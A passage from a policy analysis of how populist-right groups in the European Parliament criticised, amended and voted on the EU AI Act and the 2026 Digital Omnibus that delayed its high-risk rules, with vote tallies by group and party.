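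Vincenzo Sofo of Brothers of Italy (ECR) gave a more relevant example in March 2024. He said Google's image generator had recently refused to produce portraits of white men because its makers had filled it with "woke" algorithms. The episode shows that a developer's choices can skew what an AI system produces. But it concerns a private company's product, and it could support a call for more regulation as easily as for less.

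### How the populist complaint differs from others

Many people outside the populist right also thought the Act went too far. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, complained in June 2023 that fear had driven many of the proposals, and asked for more exemptions for small firms. Mihai Tudose, a Romanian Social Democrat, wrote that the EU was once again a champion of regulation but not of innovation. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2023) said the law must not become an "AI prevention act". Pablo Arias Echeverría of Spain's People's Party welcomed the Act in March 2024 but warned against over-regulation in a race with the United States.

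The most specific objection came from ECR. Eugen Jurzyca, a Slovak member, wrote in June 2023 that Britain regulated AI at a tenth of the EU's cost by relying on principles such as fairness and transparency. He objected in particular to the duty on companies to look after their staff's AI literacy. He did not supply the evidence his cost comparison needs, but legislators could act on his complaint about AI literacy by deleting the duty.

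Populist-right politicians seldom named a provision they would remove. More often, they used the Act to support a broader complaint about who was governing Europe and why it was declining. Olivier blamed a "degrowth" ideology that he attributed to the Greens, and said the EU had given up on the idea of power. Anderson linked AI to internet censorship during the pandemic. Buchheit objected to the rules because they came from the EU, whereas Voss and Schwab wanted EU rules that worked better for industry. Buchheit's objection is the most distinctively nationalist, but Lacapelle did not raise it when he spoke for all of ID in the same month.

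The criticism became harsher after the Act passed. Vistisen was positive about the Act in 2023 and voted for it in 2024, but by September 2025 he was saying that America innovated and China copied quickly while Europe only regulated. Draghi's report may have made such criticism more respectable in the meantime, and a party risks little by attacking a law that has already passed. There is less on record from ESN, but by June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, both ESN and PfE were calling for more simplification than Parliament was offering, as were the liberals of Renew Europe.

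## Motions, votes and programmes to delay, loosen or repeal the Act

The populist right could do more than criticise the AI Act once the Commission reopened it by proposing the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the proposal as an attempt to fix specific problems in applying the Act and to lighten its burden. One problem was that the technical standards companies needed were late.

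Delaying the Act would give a company that sells hiring software more time to meet the same requirements, while amending it could permanently free the company from some of them. Repeal would remove them all, along with the ban on social scoring and the rules for general-purpose models. MEPs could not propose a repeal, but they could use the Omnibus to seek a longer delay or deeper cuts.

PfE and ESN tabled 15 amendments to it between them. Each applied to a single article or recital, so none would have repealed the Act. Their member parties could still have called for repeal in national programmes or speeches.

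### What PfE and ESN asked for in March 2026

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew Europe, led Parliament's work on the Omnibus. The two lead committees approved their report on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. The plenary voted eight days later. The European Parliament's *Résultats des votes* (2026) lists six amendments from PfE, nine from ESN and fourteen from ECR. One ESN and one ECR amendment lapsed, and MEPs rejected the rest.

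One of PfE's amendments would have changed the dates on which the high-risk duties begin, but it failed by 438 votes to 189. Another would have deleted the Commission's changes to Article 75, which gave the AI Office in Brussels more power to supervise AI systems, including some run by very large online platforms. It failed by 443 to 195. With this amendment, PfE turned the complaint about power in Brussels into a specific legislative demand. The demand was fairly modest, since it would have stopped a further transfer of power but left the Act's common rules in place.

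The group's most detailed proposal would have let smaller companies meet parts of the rules on risk management, training data, documentation, logging and conformity assessment "in a simplified manner". These rules make up most of the work that the hiring-software company faces. To qualify, a company would have had to train its AI system, or the model underneath it, on computers located in the EU.

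MEPs voted separately on the simplified rules, which received 206 votes, and the condition, which received 112. PfE and ESN had 110 members voting at the end of that session, so they may have supported the condition while ECR did not, but the totals can't confirm this. The condition follows from National Rally's complaint about dependence on American technology, but it would have undermined the promised relief. A ten-person French company that built its product on an American model might not have qualified for the simplified rules, while a small American company could have qualified by renting a data centre in Ireland.

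PfE also proposed changing the duty on AI literacy and inserting text at the end of the Act's list of banned practices. The insertion suggests that the group wanted to prohibit something more, not simply to reduce regulation.

Eight of ESN's nine amendments concerned data. Six were to a new article on using sensitive personal data to detect bias, and two were to the existing article on training data. The voting list shows which part of the text each amendment would change but not its wording, so it doesn't show whether ESN wanted to protect privacy or weaken checks for bias. AfD politicians had previously argued for both.

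Both groups still supported the bill after their amendments failed. Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's roll call, all 83 PfE members who voted were in favour, including those from National Rally, Lega, Fidesz, Vox and the FPÖ. Of ESN's 27 members, 25 voted in favour. The other two, Marcin Sypniewski and Stanisław Tyszka, abstained; both had been elected for Poland's Confederation.

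Every AfD member who took part voted for the bill, including Markus Buchheit, who had opposed any EU rules on AI two years earlier. His vote was consistent with that view, since someone who thinks the EU should not regulate AI at all can still prefer a later and lighter EU law to the one already in force.

### The agreement of 7 May and the attempt to reject it

Negotiators from Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement early on 7 May. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year to 2 August 2028, according to European Outdoor Group's *European Parliament adopts Provisional agreement on AI Omnibus*.

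The agreement tightened the Act in one respect by banning "nudifier" tools, which make sexual images of people without their consent, after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that the ban also covers using AI to create child sexual abuse material, and that the agreement removed overlapping safety rules for machinery.

The two committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). In plenary two weeks later, the three groups on the right withdrew most of the support they had given in March. The figures below show votes for, votes against and abstentions. The June figures come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

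| Vote | All members | PfE | ESN | ECR | The Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's opening position, 26 March 2026 | 569–45–23 | 83–0–0 | 25–0–2 | 74–0–0 | 9–25–3 |
| Final vote, 16 June 2026 | 423–57–174 | 20–6–51 | 0–0–22 | 13–0–62 | 8–31–2 |

Before the final vote, PfE tried to stop the law altogether by tabling a motion to reject the provisional agreement, according to Pisonero Hernàndez's *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*. The motion was probably *Enmienda 119*, an amendment that Virginie Joron of National Rally tabled in PfE's name, since the agreement itself was amendment 118. Amendment 119 failed by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions.

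PfE had 85 members, so at least 50 of the 135 came from other groups, or at least 58 if only the 77 PfE members who took part in the final vote were present. Many of them may have been on the left. In the final vote, 51 members outside PfE opposed the law: 31 from The Left, 14 non-attached members, four Social Democrats and two Greens. Together with PfE's 77, they would make 128, seven short of the 135.

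Some evidence for this comes from France. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that French Socialists voted against the text in the "decisive vote" on the agreement. Only four members of the Socialist group opposed the law in the end, so the "decisive vote" may have been the one on PfE's motion. ESN's 22 members may also have voted for the motion. ECR cannot have supported the motion as a bloc if PfE did, because the two groups together had more than 150 members present.

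If this reading is right, the motion drew votes from people who thought the Omnibus cut too little and people who thought it cut too much, so the 135 votes are a poor measure of support for PfE's position.

The motion would also have been a poor way to get lighter rules. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a copy of Parliament's announcement, the amending law had to be in place before 2 August 2026, when the existing high-risk rules were due to start. That was less than seven weeks after the vote. Without the amending law, the hiring-software company would have faced the full requirements that summer, and the ban on nudifiers would have been lost along with the rest of the deal.

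PfE may have expected the motion to fail and used it to register a protest. It may also have hoped to force new negotiations, a tactic that had worked on another bill. In November 2025 Parliament voted by 382 to 249 to loosen rules on companies' sustainability reports and supply chains. Anders Vistisen of the Danish People's Party says in Brussels Signal's *‘EPP joins new right-wing majority’ in European Parliament, say Patriots* that PfE had "succeeded in reopening the legislative process" on that bill. The AI file had a much tighter deadline, which made the same tactic riskier for companies.

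After the motion failed, only six PfE members voted against the law. The others could no longer get a text they preferred, and most chose not to obstruct this one.

### How PfE's parties divided in June

PfE's 20 votes in favour came from a minority of its parties. HowTheyVote.eu's totals for individual countries give a partial picture:

- **Czechia:** 17 of the country's 21 MEPs voted for the law and none against. At most 12 of the 17 can have sat outside PfE, so at least five belonged to it. Most of PfE's Czech members are from ANO.
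- **France:** only seven MEPs from any party voted in favour, while 57 abstained. Most of National Rally's roughly 30 members therefore withheld their support, and at least a dozen must have abstained.
- **Netherlands:** six MEPs voted against. This matches both PfE's total of six votes against and the six seats that the Party for Freedom won in 2024, so the party may account for all of them.

ANO had a reason to differ from National Rally. Its leader, Andrej Babiš, had been Czech prime minister since December 2025, so his government had taken part in the negotiations on the Council's side.

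In the vote on the final version of the law that loosened the AI Act, all 22 ESN members who took part abstained, including those from AfD. AfD had also abstained on the AI Act itself.

In ECR, 17% of voting members supported the deal, compared with 26% in PfE. The Sweden Democrats, who sit in ECR, must all have voted for it, because all 21 Swedish MEPs took part, none of them abstained, and nobody in ECR voted against it. Two of the party's members had voted against the AI Act itself in 2024.

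### Too little relief or too much

In the debate on 15 June, according to Agence Europe, Piotr Müller of Poland's Law and Justice said that ECR would abstain because the law did not do enough to simplify the rules and support AI development. PfE and ESN shared the complaint about simplification, but that complaint does not fully explain why they had voted for the bill in March, when Parliament had also just rejected their amendments. A likelier reason is that the March vote opened negotiations that might still have improved the text, while the June vote ended them.

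ECR stated its alternative most clearly. Pisonero Hernàndez reports that the group's amendments would have kept research, testing and development outside the Act until a system went on the market, and tied the "high-risk" label to a genuine safety function. Parliament never voted on these proposals because a majority supported the compromise. After the March vote, the group had already used *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe’s innovators* to accuse the EPP and Renew of talking about competitiveness and then voting against it.

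The three groups had a fair point about the size of the relief. Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026) notes that the law widened exemptions for smaller companies and reduced paperwork. But the law's main measure was the delay, which does not make the requirements cheaper to meet once they apply.

Supporters of the law put more weight on certainty, arguing that companies should not have to comply before the standards and other guidance were ready. The EPP Group's *Make it easier for EU companies to develop and use AI* (2026) quotes Kokalari as wanting to give companies more time and remove duplicate rules. The lack of standards is a strong argument for a short delay, because a company that guesses what a requirement means may spend heavily on the wrong system, and one that waits may break the law. It is a weaker argument for permanent exemptions,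 because the lack is temporary.

Human rights organisations also wanted MEPs to reject the deal, but for the opposite reason to PfE. In Amnesty International's *EU*, Amnesty, European Digital Rights, Access Now and others said the Omnibus "should never have been put forward". They thought it weakened the Act and made it normal to reopen protections for fundamental rights. After the vote, Naranjo made a similar argument in *The AI Omnibus*, written for the civil liberties group Liberties. The Greens and The Left also saw no need to reopen the Act, although they welcomed the ban on nudifiers.

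The harm they had in mind falls on people outside the companies. A job applicant whom a biased program marks down in early 2027 will not have the Act's high-risk protections, which would have applied from August 2026 under the original timetable. Data protection and equality law still apply, but they do not require the company to test its software before selling it. How serious this loss is depends partly on whether regulators could have enforced the rules in 2026 without finished standards. PfE and ESN did not settle that question by asking for more relief, and the organisations that opposed any delay also needed to answer it.

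### Where the delay came from

The Commission, the member states' governments and the mainstream groups in Parliament were behind the delay. The Commission proposed it, and the Council settled its position before Parliament did. In March, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act*, Kokalari and McNamara proposed the same timetable as the Council for the high-risk duties.

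Critics on the left mostly blamed business. Amnesty and its partners said the deal encouraged industry lobbying, and the Greens spoke of an "aggressive Tech lobby" and a handful of German companies. These are opponents' descriptions, but large business groups did campaign openly on the Omnibus.

The main evidence that the populist right had some influence comes from the last stage of the talks. Negotiators had hoped to finish by 28 April, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026). Greens/EFA said in *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), published on 29 April, that after twelve hours of negotiation the EPP and Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen had found a far-right majority in Parliament to halt the talks. The Greens' negotiator, Markéta Gregorová, said the EPP and part of Renew were putting exemptions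 for industry ahead of the ban on nudifiers.

The Greens have an interest in linking the EPP to the far right, and their statement does not describe what PfE or ESN members did. The talks produced a deal eight days later that included both the ban and the concession on machinery. If the Greens were right, PfE and ESN may have strengthened the EPP's bargaining position by giving it another possible majority. PfE then tried to reject what the EPP had obtained.

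On 16 June the EPP, PfE, ESN and ECR together had enough members for that possible majority, with 342 of the 654 who voted. But the EPP did not use it to pass PfE's amendments in March. The most popular of these received 206 votes, fewer than the EPP and PfE would have had together. PfE and ESN were usually on the losing side in Parliament. EUmatrix, which tracks votes there, counted PfE on the winning side in about 38% of votes and ESN in 31%, compared with 52% for ECR and 94% for the EPP.

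The populist right was able to influence the sustainability vote of November 2025 because the EPP chose to work with it. Mary Khan of AfD celebrated the result as the fall of the cordon sanitaire. But on AI, the EPP kept its agreement with the Social Democrats and Renew, even though its rapporteur, Kokalari, used much the same language as the populist right. "We have over-regulated Europe," Kokalari told the chamber in June, according to Brussels Signal.

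PfE, ESN and ECR could not have blocked the final text alone. Even if all their participating members had voted against it, the law would have passed by 390 votes to 225. The EPP, the Social Democrats and Renew cast 338 votes in favour, enough to outvote everyone else in the chamber. The Council of the European Union adopted the law on 29 June. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 27 July as the date of the law's entry into force, six days before the original high-risk rules would have applied.
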